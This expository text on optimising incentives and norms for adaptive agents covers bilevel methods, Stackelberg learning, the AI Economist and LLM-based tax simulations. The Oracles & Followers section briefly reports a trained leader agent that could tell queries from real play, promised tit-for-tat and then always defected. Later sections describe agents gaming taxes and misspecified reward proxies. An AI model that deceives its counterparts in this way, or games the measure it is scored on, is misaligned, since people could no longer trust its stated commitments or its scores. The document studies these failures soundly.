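With a tax of t per hour, the workshop stops when 10 - x = t, so it chooses x = 10 - t. A tax of 4 reduces the hours to 6. The workshop then gains 42 before tax and the neighbours lose 24, so welfare is 18. The tax payment doesn't count because the town receives what the workshop pays. For taxes of up to 10, welfare is

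W(t) = 10 + 4t - t²/2,

which is highest at t = 4.

A rule-maker who holds behaviour fixed at 10 hours calculates a welfare of 10 for every tax, so the calculation gives no reason to choose one tax over another. The forecast of revenue would also be wrong. A tax of 5 would seem to raise 50, but it raises only 25. The chain rule shows what is missing:

dW/dt = (direct effect of the tax) + (effect of hours on welfare) × (effect of the tax on hours) = 0 + (6 - x) × (-1).

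At 10 hours this equals 4, all of it from the workshop's response. The tax society of Montes and Sierra also leaves out this kind of effect, since its evaders never change their behaviour.

### Solving the inner game for every rule

The most direct method is to propose a rule, let the agents adapt until they reach an equilibrium, score the result and repeat with another rule. For the workshop, taxes of 0, 2 and 8 give welfare of 10, 16 and 10, and a parabola through these points peaks at 4, which is the next tax to try. In more complicated cases, a genetic algorithm or Bayesian optimization can choose the next rule. *Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes earlier work that used Bayesian optimization in this way and treated the agents' learning as a black box.

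The rule-maker only needs to be able to run the agents or a faithful simulation of them. The method can find the best rule if the outer search is thorough and the agents reach equilibrium each time, but it requires a lot of computation. The genetic algorithm in the tax society examines up to 50,000 norm systems. If the agents needed 1,000 practice runs to adapt to each one, that would add up to 50 million runs to the 25 million that the search already uses.

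### Differentiating through the response

A rule-maker who knows the slope of the agents' response can improve the rule step by step instead of trying many rules. The workshop's condition 10 - x - t = 0 shows that hours fall by 1 when the tax rises by 1. For k agents, Niu, Wang and Ziani (2025), in *Finding a Multiple Follower Stackelberg Equilibrium*, give the general formula

dy/dN = -H_y⁻¹ H_N.

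H_y describes how each agent's marginal cost changes with every agent's strategy, and H_N describes how it changes with the rules. Both contain second derivatives of the agents' cost functions, so the rule-maker has to know these functions in detail. The rule-maker also has to invert H_y, which takes a lot of computation. This matrix has 40,000 entries for 200 agents who each choose one number, and a trillion for a single agent that is a neural network with a million parameters.

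Newer methods avoid this matrix by solving the agents' problem twice. The second time, they add a small share c of the rule-maker's objective to the agents' own. With no tax and c = 0.01, the workshop chooses about 9.96 hours in the second solution, compared with 10 in the first. The difference divided by c is 3.96, close to the true slope of 4. This works because the workshop's reaction to a small change in its objective is enough to work out how it would react to a tax.

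Dividing by a small c magnifies noise. If each estimate of the hours had an independent error of 0.1, the estimated slope would have an error of about 14. In *Improved Sample Complexity Analysis For First Order Bilevel Reinforcement Learning*, Gaur, Saxena and Aggarwal (2026) therefore evaluate both versions of the agent on the same simulated trajectories, so that most of the noise cancels.

Another option is to train a neural network to predict equilibria and differentiate through it. Thoma, Piliouras and Marris (2026) do this in *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks* for contract design, machine scheduling and adjusting a game to produce a chosen equilibrium. For each task, they train a second network that proposes rule changes for games with two to sixteen actions per player. The second network doesn't need a new search for each game, but its quality depends on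 the gradients of the first network, which was trained only to predict equilibria.

Gradient methods usually guarantee only a stationary point, where small changes to the rule don't improve the score. Suppose the search for a workshop tax starts at 12. At that tax, the workshop is closed and welfare is zero. Welfare would still be zero at 11.9 or 12.1, so the slope is zero and the search stops.

### Learning at two speeds

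The rule-maker can also adjust the rule while the agents are still learning, provided that it moves more slowly than they do. In *Adaptive Incentive Design with Learning Agents*, Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) update the price that each agent i pays per unit of activity as follows:

new price = (1 - β) × old price + β × externality.

The externality is the marginal cost of the agent's activity to society minus its marginal cost to the agent. For the workshop, it is always 4. With β = 0.1, a tax that starts at zero reaches 3.6 after 22 updates and keeps approaching 4. A tax that starts at 12 also falls towards 4, so this method does not get stuck where the gradient search did. In a two-road example from Maheshwari and colleagues, nearly all the tolls at which a gradient-based update stops are suboptimal.

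Large updates can be unstable if the harm depends on the activity. Suppose the harm is x²/2, so the externality is x. A town that sets the tax equal to the latest externality would respond to 10 hours with a tax of 10. The workshop would close, the externality would fall to zero, and the town would abolish the tax. The workshop would then return to 10 hours, and the cycle would repeat. With β = 0.1, the tax settles at 5, which is optimal.

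Agents who adapt gradually also need time to catch up with each rule change. Maheshwari and colleagues shrink both step sizes over time, but shrink the rule-maker's faster. For example, the agents' step size can be k^(-0.6) and the rule-maker's 1/k, where k counts the updates. By the thousandth update, the rule-maker's steps are about 16 times smaller than the agents'.

The rule-maker must be able to calculate the externality at the agents' current behaviour, but doesn't need to know how they learn. Sometimes knowing the harm is enough, as in the workshop example. Maheshwari and colleagues prove that every fixed point of this process is socially optimal if each set of prices has a unique equilibrium and the social cost is strictly convex. Convergence requires further conditions, including that the agents would reach equilibrium if prices stayed fixed. The method may set a different price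 for each agent, whereas many norms must treat everyone alike.

If the rule-maker can't calculate externalities, it can vary the rule slightly and observe how its own score changes. *Nested Extremum Seeking Converges to Stackelberg Equilibrium* (2026) proves that this approach comes close to a Stackelberg equilibrium when the agents adapt fast enough for the rule-maker to see their full response.

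### Training followers for every rule

Gerstgrasser and Parkes (2022), in *Oracles & Followers*, train the agents once, before the search for a rule begins:

1. Give the follower a different random leader policy in each episode, along with a description of that policy. The follower learns to respond well to any policy described to it.
2. Keep the follower fixed and train the leader. In each episode, ask the leader how it would act in various situations, and give the answers to the follower as the description.

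For the workshop, this would mean training it on random taxes until it learned to choose 10 - t hours. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the description consists of three answers: the leader's move at the start, after the other player cooperates, and after the other player defects.

Gerstgrasser and Parkes tested the method on 12 two-player games of ten rounds each. It reached or came very close to the best possible result in about 50,000 steps. An earlier method that retrained the follower for each leader policy needed at least 500,000 steps, and in most of the harder games it had not come close after two million. They also compare their 50,000 steps with 1.28 billion for a third method, but that figure is the full length of the third method's training, and it may have succeeded much earlier.

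Their theory shows that the leader's best policy forms a Stackelberg equilibrium with the follower's response if three conditions hold:

- **The follower responds optimally to every leader policy.** A follower that has practised on too few rules can make a bad rule look good.
- **The leader earns reward only after the follower has adapted.** Otherwise it may prefer rules that agents learn quickly to rules that work better in the end. The AI Economist, which learns tax policy, appears to break this condition.
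- **The leader acts as it said it would.** In one experiment, a leader that could tell questions from real play promised tit-for-tat, which made the follower cooperate, and then always defected.

A leader trained by reinforcement learning must also face the questions in its own episodes. If the follower cooperates because the leader would punish defection, the leader never punishes anyone and may not learn that the threat matters. Gerstgrasser and Parkes prove that two standard learning methods can fail for this reason. Evolutionary search can still work because it compares whole policies.

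### Several equilibria under one rule

Suppose a driver values a stop at the school gate at 8 euros, and the warden catches one stop in five. A fine of 40 euros makes the driver indifferent between stopping and driving on. The optimistic version of the bilevel problem assumes that agents break ties in the rule-maker's favour, so 40 euros is enough to deter the driver. The pessimistic version assumes the opposite, so the fine must be at least slightly higher, and an extra cent is enough.

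Ties like this are easy to break, but equilibria between several agents are harder to deal with. Suppose two families each decide whether to walk or drive to school. Driving is worth 3 to a family. Walking is worth 4 if the other family also walks, but 0 if the other family drives, because the traffic makes walking dangerous. It is an equilibrium for both families to walk, which is worth 8 in total, and also for both to drive, which is worth 6.

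An optimistic council would do nothing and expect the families to walk, while a pessimistic one might promise 3.10 to any family that walks alone. Walking would then be better for each family whatever the other did, so both would walk and the council would never have to pay.

*Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (Wei, Han and Fu, 2026) solves the optimistic version for several independent followers who receive payments. Its algorithm converges to a stationary point even if a follower has several optimal strategies. The optimistic version suits followers willing to help the leader, but a council that can't rely on such help may get a worse result than predicted.

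The pessimistic version is probably harder to compute. Aussel and colleagues prove that when all objectives and constraints are linear, deciding whether the leader can reach a given score is NP-complete in the optimistic version. In the pessimistic version, the same question is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, even with only two followers. There is no such gap with a single follower.

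Many algorithms avoid the choice by assuming a unique response. *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (2026) does so with entropy regularization, which rewards the follower for acting somewhat randomly. A driver of this kind might stop with probability

1 / (1 + exp((expected fine - 8) / τ)),

where τ sets the amount of randomness. With τ = 1, fines of 40, 50 and 60 euros would lead to stopping 50%, 12% and 2% of the time. The response is then unique and changes smoothly with the fine, which gradient methods need.

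With several agents, a little randomness can still leave more than one possible outcome. If the two families choose in this way with τ = 0.2, they can settle on either almost always walking or almost always driving. With τ = 0.5, only the driving outcome remains. A modeller who picks τ for mathematical convenience may therefore be deciding which outcome the rule-maker plans for.

Thoma and colleagues instead use correlated equilibria, in which a coordinator recommends an action to each agent and no agent gains by ignoring the recommendation. They select the most random correlated equilibrium, which is always unique. This is reasonable if the rule-maker can send recommendations, but without them agents may reach a different equilibrium.

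### Agents who never settle

Learning agents may not reach an equilibrium. According to *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026), no known learning method that is practical to compute reaches a Nash equilibrium in every game from every starting point. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) cites numerical studies in which learning is typically chaotic. An algorithm that scores a rule only after the agents converge might therefore never score it.

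One solution is for the rule-maker to score each rule by how the agents behave after a fixed amount of learning, instead of waiting for them to reach an equilibrium. This score is well defined even if they never reach one, but the result applies only to agents who learn in roughly the same way as those used for scoring.

The rule-maker can also try to steer the learning. In the school example, a family does better by walking only if the other walks more than 75% of the time, so families that start out driving will probably keep driving. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (2023) uses payments similar to the promise of 3.10, plus a small bonus for the desired action, to lead no-regret learners to a chosen equilibrium. No-regret learners are agents whose average loss, compared with the best single action in hindsight, shrinks to zero. The average payment per round also shrinks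 towards zero, but a fixed total budget is not enough, because the agents can spend nearly all their time in the bad equilibrium without much regret.

A rule-maker who knows exactly how agents learn may do better by changing the rules over time than by committing to one rule. But Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) prove in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can always find a sequence of rules whose payoff per round is within a certain constant of the best. The result holds for many common learning algorithms. The problem is much easier when one side's gain is the other's loss, but most norms are not meant for such conflicts.

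### The strongest guarantees so far

Recent theorems give the number of samples an algorithm needs to bring the slope of the rule-maker's score close to zero. For a single learning agent, the best rate in 2025 was about ε⁻³ samples to reduce the squared slope to ε. Gaur and colleagues improved this to about ε⁻², and *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal, 2026) achieves the same rate. For agents with opposed interests, *Bilevel Optimization over Saddle Points of Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Zheng, King and Lu, 2026) achieves about ε⁻³. Niu and colleagues cover k agents in a more general game, but measure the slope itself instead of its square. The last column of the table puts the rates on a common scale, ignoring logarithmic factors.

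| Source | Agents | Important condition | Extra work to halve the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saxena and colleagues | one | the agent can nearly represent the ideal random policy | 16 times the samples |
| Gaur and colleagues | one | strong pull towards a reference policy | 16 times the samples |
| Zheng and colleagues | opponents in a zero-sum game | regularized game | 64 times the samples |
| Niu and colleagues | k agents | strongly monotone game, which has only one equilibrium | just over 64 times the gradient evaluations |

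The bound from Niu and colleagues also grows with the square of the number of agents, so going from 10 agents to 200 multiplies it by 400. For very large populations, *Learning in Stackelberg Mean Field Games* (2025) replaces the individuals with one representative agent and the average behaviour of the rest. Zeng, Evans and colleagues prove that their method converges to a stationary point if part of the leader's gradient is a good enough substitute for the whole gradient.

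The conditions behind these results limit how far they apply to norms. Gaur and colleagues show that an assumption behind the earlier ε⁻³ result can fail even for well-behaved policies. Their theorem replaces it with a penalty that keeps the agent near a reference policy, so it has little bearing on agents who respond to a new tax by behaving completely differently. The theorem also covers only rules that change the agent's rewards, such as taxes and fines, and not regimented norms, which change what the agent can do. All four results guarantee only a stationary point, which may not be the best rule.

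### When preferences are unknown

A rule-maker may have to learn what agents want from how they respond. *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* (2026) presents a method that does this while steering the agents towards the social optimum. The method's average loss from not knowing their preferences at the start shrinks to zero, but it requires a condition on the agents' costs that makes their response to each incentive unique. *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2026) presents a method with the same aim for games that develop over time, using noisy observations of the agents' responses.

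Without such structure, learning can be impossible. *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues, 2026) studies a leader who meets a follower with randomly drawn preferences in each round and knows nothing about the possible preferences. If the leader sees only the follower's action, no algorithm can guarantee that the leader's average loss shrinks to zero. If the leader also learns the follower's preferences after each round, an algorithm can keep the average loss over T rounds to roughly 1/√T.

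Agents may also change their behaviour to influence the rule. If the workshop whose harm is x²/2 realized that the town would eventually set the tax equal to its hours, it would maximize 10x - x²/2 - x². It would then work 3.3 hours instead of the optimal 5, and welfare would be 22.2 instead of 25. The update that Maheshwari and colleagues propose reaches the optimum only if agents take the current prices as given.

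## What happens when a learning system sets the policy?

The AI Economist is a program that uses reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards) to set income taxes in a small simulated economy. Researchers at Salesforce Research and Harvard presented it in 2020 and published a revised version in 2022. Its agents learn how much to work under the current tax rates, and its planner, which acts as the government, can change the rates every year. In the tax society of Montes and Sierra, by contrast, nobody reacts to the taxes, and the 12 numbers stay fixed for the whole run.

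### An economy of gatherers and builders

In the original version, *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020) puts four agents on a grid with wood, stone and water. The agents can collect materials, trade them for coins and build houses. A house takes one unit of wood and one of stone. More skilled agents earn more coins per house, and the four earn 11.3, 13.3, 16.5 and 22.2. A run has 1,000 steps, divided into ten tax years.

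Agents like coins and dislike effort. In the settings listed by Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), an agent with C coins and a total effort of L has the utility

u = (C^0.77 - 1) / 0.77 - L.

Building a house adds 2.1 to L, a move or a collected resource adds 0.21, and a trade adds 0.05. Suppose an agent has 100 coins and the materials for a house that would earn it 10 more. The 10 coins are worth 3.4 in utility, more than the 2.1 for building, so it builds. At a 60% tax rate, it would keep 4 of the 10 coins and get back 1.5 of the 6 it paid in tax, because the government divides all revenue equally among the four agents. Those 5.5 coins are worth 1.9, less than the 2.1 for building, so it would not build. Because of this refund, a 60% rate in the four-agent economy discourages work only about as much as a 45% rate would in a large country.

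The planner sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets, and all agents face the same schedule. The bracket limits come from the US federal income tax, with one coin equal to 1,000 dollars. Each rate applies only to the part of an income within its bracket. Under the 2018 US rates, an agent who earned 100 coins would owe 10% of the first 9.7 coins, 12% of the next 29.8, 22% of the next 44.7 and 24% of the rest, for a total of 18.2 coins. The planner can choose any rate from 0 to 100% in steps of 5 points, which allows about 1.8 billion tax schedules. It observes the market, what each agent owns and what each earned in the previous year, but not the agents' skills.

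The main objective is equality × productivity. Productivity is the total number of coins. Equality is 1 minus the Gini index, rescaled so that it is 0 when one agent owns everything. The revised version, *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022), also trains planners to maximize an average of the agents' utilities that gives more weight to poorer agents.

### Keeping the training stable

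Agents who have not yet learned to earn money pay for their effort and get little in return. If the planner also takes most of their income, they may learn to do nothing, and the planner then can't find out which taxes work. Zheng and colleagues therefore introduce the difficulties gradually:

1. Train the agents without taxes for 50 million steps, and phase in the cost of effort during this time.
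2. Introduce taxes, with a maximum rate that rises from 10% to 100%.
3. Make the planner choose its rates almost at random at first, so that the agents experience many different schedules.
4. Slowly reduce this randomness, and let the planner and the agents adapt to each other for the rest of another billion steps.

The planner's score falls while the random taxes phase in, then starts to rise after about 30 million steps. If the randomness disappears too quickly, the planner fails to improve, because agents that still respond badly to taxes give it misleading scores. Gerstgrasser and Parkes also train followers on random policies but then keep the followers fixed, whereas the AI Economist's agents continue to learn.

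This procedure doesn't guarantee that the planner finds the best taxes. Repeated runs in the same economy end with similar schedules, at a median distance of 0.15, compared with 0.57 for schedules from different economies or objectives. If the differences were equal across the seven brackets, these distances would mean about 6 and 22 percentage points per bracket. However, all the runs follow the same training plan, so they could all be wrong in the same way.

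### The Saez formula

The main comparison is with a formula that Emmanuel Saez derived in 2001. It gives the best tax rate at an income of z:

rate = (1 - G) / (1 - G + a × e).

- G is the value to society of an extra coin for people who earn more than z, compared with an extra coin for the average person.
- a is larger when many people earn close to z relative to the number who earn more.
- e is the elasticity of income, the percentage by which income rises when the share that people keep after tax rises by 1%.

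A higher rate at z raises money from everyone who earns more than z, but mainly discourages people who earn close to z. The best rate is therefore lower when many people earn about z or when they respond strongly. For example, if G = 0.4 and a = 2, an elasticity of 0.87 gives a rate of 26%, and an elasticity of 3 gives 9%.

Zheng and colleagues first tested the planner in an economy that fits the formula's assumptions. Each of 100 agents chooses its working hours once, and no agent's choice affects another's. An agent's utility is its income after tax minus 0.0005 × hours^3.5, which implies an elasticity of 0.4. The planner's taxes closely matched the Saez taxes, and the difference in welfare was not statistically significant.

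In the economy with building and trade, the standard estimate of the elasticity, which compares total incomes under different flat taxes, was about 0.87. But when Zheng and colleagues tried many elasticities in the formula, welfare was highest at about 3. They attribute much of this gap to interactions between the agents. When the tax on incomes between 204 and 510 coins rises, the best builder buys less wood and stone, and prices fall. The two least skilled agents then earn less, even though their incomes never reach that bracket. The formula ignores this effect, and a higher elasticity partly makes up for it by lowering the rates. The search may also have corrected for the formula's weights, which only approximate the planner's objectives.

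### How much better were the learned taxes?

In the 2020 version, the planner's taxes scored 16% higher on equality × productivity than the Saez taxes. Compared with no taxes, they raised equality by 47% and lowered productivity by 11%. That version used an estimated elasticity in the Saez formula, whereas the 2022 version used the elasticity that worked best. The table shows the planner's lead over the Saez taxes in the 2022 version, on a map where agents can reach all the resources.

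| Objective | 4 agents | 10 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Equality × productivity | 12% | 8.6% |
| Weighted average of utilities | 8% | 2% |

The stronger baseline may explain part of the drop from 16% to 12%, although the 2022 planner also trained for longer. The second row is the fairer comparison because Saez derived the formula for weighted utilities, not the product of equality and productivity. The lead on weighted utilities is small with ten agents.

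With ten agents, the US rates often scored higher than the Saez taxes on equality × productivity. On one of the six maps, the planner's lead over the US rates on this objective was not statistically significant.

The learned schedules differ from both baselines. US rates rise with income, while the Saez rates in this economy mostly fall. With four agents, the planner set the highest rates on income between 39 and 160 coins, and the lowest on the brackets just below and above that range.

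### Specialization and tax gaming

Less skilled agents learned to collect and sell materials, and the most skilled learned to buy materials and build, although nobody programmed them to take up these occupations. This is what economists would expect, and it suggests that the agents respond sensibly to incentives.

The agents also learned to reduce their taxes by moving income between years. Suppose the rate is 40% on the first 160 coins and 10% on anything above that. An agent that earns 160 coins in each of two years pays 64 coins per year, or 128 in total. If it earns 320 coins in one year and nothing in the other, it pays 64 + 16 = 80. Zheng and colleagues call this tax gaming rather than evasion, because the agents can't hide income. It appeared under the learned taxes and the Saez taxes, but not under the US rates, where uneven incomes lead to higher taxes.

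The learned taxes still raised the most revenue, even though they lost more of it as gaming increased. A government could stop this kind of gaming by taxing each agent's average income over several years. The planner could not find this solution because, like the genetic algorithm of Montes and Sierra, it could only change the numbers in existing rules.

### From taxes to pandemic policy

*Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (Trott, Srinivasa et al., 2021) applied the same approach to COVID-19. In its simulation, which advances one day at a time, the 50 US states and Washington, D.C. decide how strict their public health measures should be, and the federal government decides how much to pay citizens directly. Stricter measures reduce deaths but increase unemployment. Federal payments make unemployment easier to bear, which can lead states to choose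 stricter measures, but they cost the country money. Each government maximizes a weighted combination of health and economic output.

Trott and colleagues fitted the simulation to real data on infections, vaccinations and unemployment. They report that the learned policies achieved significantly higher welfare in the simulation than the baseline policies. This held for a wide range of weights on health and the economy, and when they made the simulated infection rates too high or too low.

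### Larger populations

The AI Economist's economy with building and trade had at most ten agents. *TaxAI* (Mi, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) simulates an economy with up to 10,000 households, calibrated with real data. It is based on the Bewley-Aiyagari model, a standard economic model in which households save because their future earnings are uncertain. Households choose how much to work and save. The rest of the economy consists of a firm, a bank and a government. The government can tax income, wealth and consumption, and can aim for growth, equality, welfare or a combination.

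Mi and colleagues compared seven reinforcement learning methods with two traditional ones and report that reinforcement learning did better. Their simulated households also learned to avoid taxes, so tax avoidance is not unique to the simulation with wood and stone.

More recent systems replace the trained agents with language models. In *LLM Economist*, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, plays 100 workers. Each worker gets a wage level and a written persona, such as a teacher who supports higher taxes on the wealthy, and chooses to work between 0 and 100 hours per week. The planner, another copy of the model, can raise or lower each of the seven US tax rates by up to 20 points per tax year. The workers and the planner aren't trained further and learn only from records of earlier results in their prompts.

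With the seven US brackets, the planner's final schedule raised welfare by 93% compared with the 2024 US rates, while a schedule labelled "Saez" raised it by 114%. This contradicts the abstract's claim that the planner improves on Saez taxes. The comparison is also unusual, because the "Saez" schedule came from a search that started at the planner's solution and tried nearby rates. The result therefore shows that small changes to the planner's taxes could still raise welfare by about 10%.

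The 93% depends heavily on the personas. Workers dissatisfied with their taxes lose a fixed amount of utility, large enough that a mismatch of one tax bracket halves their utility. At the start of one run, a typical worker lost about 30,000 units to dissatisfaction, and the final schedule removed nearly all of this loss. Much of the gain may therefore come from satisfying opinions that a language model wrote for the workers. A different set of personas could lead to different taxes.

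Several changes to the setup affected how close the planner came to the best welfare:

| Change | Share of the best welfare |
|---|---|
| Tax year of 8 steps | 62% |
| Tax year of 128 steps | 90% |
| Prompt that asks for both exploring and using good schedules | 85% |
| The same prompt without the request to explore | 78% |
| The same prompt without the request to use good schedules | 63% |
| GPT-4o instead of Llama | 98% |

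Workers need about 120 steps to adapt to new taxes, which is why short tax years do badly. The gap between Llama and GPT-4o suggests that the much stronger models of 2026 would be better at finding a high score, but this would not make the personas more accurate.

Language models can also test policies in a separate simulator before choosing one. *Economic World Model* (2026) compares a language model that sets policy directly with one that first simulates the effects of several candidate policies. In both cases, the goal is to maximize GDP. In the tax task, simulation raised the total reward by about 6%, and by slightly more when an epidemic hit the economy. The model with the simulator generally chose lower and less progressive income taxes, and people worked more.

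Simulated populations can now be very large. *Predicting AI's Impact on Labor Is a Core Machine Learning Problem* (2026) describes a model of New York City with 8.4 million agents, whose overall behaviour researchers checked against census and labour statistics. But the paper warns that simulated people may reflect the language model's biases, and that results are likely to depend on how prompts and personas are worded. According to *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins* (2026), most work of this kind is not calibrated against observed behaviour.

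### Learning compared with genetic search

The table compares the main tax simulations.

| | Genetic search by Montes and Sierra | AI Economist | *LLM Economist* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 200 agents with fixed behaviour | 4 or 10 agents that learn | 100 workers played by a language model |
| Policy | 12 numbers, fixed for the run | 7 tax rates, which can change every year | 7 tax rates, which can change every year |
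| Simulated steps | up to 250 million | about 1 billion | about 6,000 |
| Result | a list of numbers | a neural network | a tax schedule and a record of earlier attempts |

The genetic algorithm uses only the grade of the final state from each run. The AI Economist's planner gets a reward at every step, equal to the change in welfare, and can learn which tax rates suit which situation. This helps if the economy changes during a run, but genetic search is simpler if a fixed set of numbers is good enough.

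The language-model planner can try at most 47 tax schedules in 6,000 steps, since each tax year lasts 128 steps, whereas the genetic search can try up to 50,000 norm systems. The planner still does well because it starts from general knowledge about taxes and can reason about the results. The main obstacle to more attempts is the simulation's speed. With 100 workers, each step takes about four seconds, so a billion steps would take 127 years.

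### Can people read and contest a learned policy?

Taxpayers can read the seven rates that the AI Economist sets for the current year, but the rule that will set next year's rates is a neural network that reacts to prices, incomes and everyone's possessions. It is much harder for a taxpayer to object to a network's weights than to a fixed fine of 60 euros, where they can argue that 40 would be enough.

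Zheng and colleagues say they can't intuitively explain the learned schedules. On some maps, water separates an area with both wood and stone from one with only stone, and the rates depend on which agents live in each area. When the objective was equality × productivity, the rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins was lower than the rates on small incomes if the two most skilled agents lived in the area with both materials, and higher if they didn't. Voters might well reject a tax law with such a rule.

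One solution is to train a simpler policy from the start. Trott and colleagues used log-linear policies for the pandemic. Such a policy scores each option with a weighted sum of inputs, such as the vaccination rate, and turns the scores into probabilities. The weights show which inputs matter and in which direction. For example, well-performing policies responded strongly to changes in recovery and vaccination rates, and public health experts could check whether that response makes sense.

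In the 2020 tax economy, though, linear planners did significantly worse than the US rates, the Saez taxes and the neural network. A simple formula may be enough when a few inputs largely determine the right response, as in an epidemic, but may be too crude when the effect of a tax depends on who trades with whom.

Another solution is to limit the form of the policy. In TaxAI, two numbers determine the whole income tax schedule. The marginal rate, which is the tax on the next unit of income, is

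1 - (1 - τ) × income^(-ξ).

τ sets the overall level, and ξ determines how quickly the rate changes with income. With τ = 0.2 and ξ = 0.1, the marginal rate is 20% at an income of 1 and about 25% at an income of 2. People can easily discuss two numbers like these. The price is that the marginal rate must either always rise or always fall with income, so this formula cannot express the AI Economist's schedule, with its high rates in the middle.

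Policies can also be easier to live with if they change slowly. Trott and colleagues suggest constraints that prevent frequent or dramatic changes, such as a doubling of tax rates. *LLM Economist* limits changes to 20 percentage points per year, but this is a weak constraint, since a rate could still rise from 10% to 30% in one year.

A language-model planner can explain its choices in words, but the reasons it gives may have had little to do with those choices. Its explanations are therefore less useful than readable rules, such as the plain-English constitutions of Kumar, Saito and colleagues.

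Zheng and colleagues expect a trade-off between simplicity and welfare, but leave measuring it to future work. A rule-maker could measure it by freezing the planner's average rates and letting the agents adapt to them. If welfare fell by only 1%, for example, the fixed schedule would probably be the better law.

### Who chose the objective?

The researchers chose equality × productivity, and this product makes a stronger judgement than its name suggests. Let x₁ to x₄ be the coins of the four agents, from poorest to richest. The formulas for equality and productivity then give

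equality × productivity = 2x₁ + (4/3)x₂ + (2/3)x₃ + 0x₄.

With 10, 20, 30 and 40 coins, for example, both sides equal 66.7. A coin for the poorest agent counts three times as much as a coin for the second richest, and a coin for the richest adds nothing to the score. Letting the richest agent keep money can raise the score only because that agent would otherwise build less, pay less tax and buy less from the others. Effort isn't part of the score either, so two economies with the same distribution of coins score the same even if people work twice as hard in one of them.

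The weighted average of utilities accounts for effort and gives every agent some weight. With ten agents, optimizing equality × productivity instead led to a visibly different tax schedule, with lower overall rates. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the ranking of the AI Economist's taxes depends on the chosen measure of welfare and on the assumption that people respond only in ways the simulation includes, which rules out moving abroad, for example.

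A rule-maker can check how sensitive a ranking is without training a new planner. Suppose the score is equality^w × productivity, where w expresses the importance of equality. With the 2020 results, the learned taxes beat having no taxes if

1.47^w × 0.89 > 1,

which holds when w is above about 0.3. Someone who cares less than that about equality would prefer no taxes to these ones. A new planner trained with a low w would probably find a better compromise, with lower taxes.

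The population can also choose the objective. In one version of *LLM Economist*, the workers elect a planner every year to set taxes. With three workers, two of them repeatedly voted each other into office, and the third had about 25% less utility. With 100 workers, the planner changed almost every year, and welfare jumped when a good policy appeared and declined under bad ones. Even with elections, a minority still needs limits on what the planner may do.

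## What goes wrong when norms are optimized for an imperfect measure of a value?

An optimized norm system can score well even if few people would want to live under it. Montes and Sierra's tax society has several examples.

The norms that score 0.95 on equality make most evaders the richest people in the society, but this barely affects the score. For example, if 190 law-abiding agents own 50 each and ten evaders own 70 each, the Gini index is 0.019 and the equality grade is 0.96. The Gini index is accurate here, since wealth is spread evenly. The problem is a missing value, because no part of the score measures whether the norms make evasion unprofitable.

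The cost of audits and the taxpayers' privacy are missing too. Catching evaders is free in the simulation, and three of the four norm systems that Montes and Sierra found set the catch rate at 44% or 45%, close to the limit of 50%.

The norms that score 0.93 on fairness were optimized for the wrong proxy. The score depends only on how many evaders are in the poorest fifth. At least 30 of the 40 agents in this group are law-abiding, even when the score is perfect. The score would be 1 whether every evader owned 49 and everyone else 50, or the evaders and 30 law-abiding agents owned nothing. The norms that the search found impoverish many law-abiding agents, which the score doesn't measure.

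Scoring only the state after ten steps sets a short horizon and ignores the earlier steps. With no evaders, a flat tax of 17% brings equality to 0.90 at the tenth step, but equality averages only 0.73 over the ten steps, compared with 0.96 under a 60% tax. The score also leaves out everything after step 10, so an evader who falls into the poorest group at step 10 and leaves it at step 11 counts as fully punished.

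*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) similarly sorts such errors into three kinds. A proxy can give the right concerns the wrong weights, measure a concept by the wrong quantities, or cover too small an area or too short a time.

### How a measure and its aim come apart

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes several mechanisms behind this. One is selection for noise, which affects every inexact measure. The others can occur even when measurements are precise.

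In extremal Goodhart, the measure tracks the aim only within the range people have observed. On ordinary streets, slower traffic is safer for children. But if a council slows traffic until the cars stand still, children may start to cross between the stopped cars, where other drivers can't see them. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this mechanism as especially worrying because behaviour can change sharply with little or no warning.

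In causal Goodhart, the rule-maker's intervention breaks the correlation between the measure and the value. Streets where many children walk to school may be safe because light traffic both encourages walking and prevents accidents. If the council pays families to walk along a main road, more children will walk, but the lorries will still be there and the road will be no safer. Every norm is an intervention, so a correlation in existing data is weak evidence that a norm based on it will work.

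Adversarial Goodhart occurs when people pursuing their own goals make the measure a worse guide to the value. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of British authorities in colonial India, who supposedly paid for dead cobras until people began breeding cobras for the reward. In the tax society, evaders who wanted to look poor could give their money to relatives before the final count. The evaders in Montes and Sierra's simulation never react to the norms, so the results can't show this kind of failure.

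### Paying only for what can be measured

Economists have studied what happens when an employer can measure only part of a job. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) derives most of its results from a model in which the burden of work on an agent depends only on the total attention it gives to all its tasks. A higher reward for one task therefore draws attention away from the others. The paper's main example is paying teachers according to test scores, which critics expect to make teachers neglect students' curiosity and creative thinking.

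Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a fixed wage can be better than any bonus, even if good measures of some results exist and agents respond strongly to incentives. This holds only if agents do some work without a bonus. More generally, the case for rewarding one activity gets weaker as competing activities become harder to measure.

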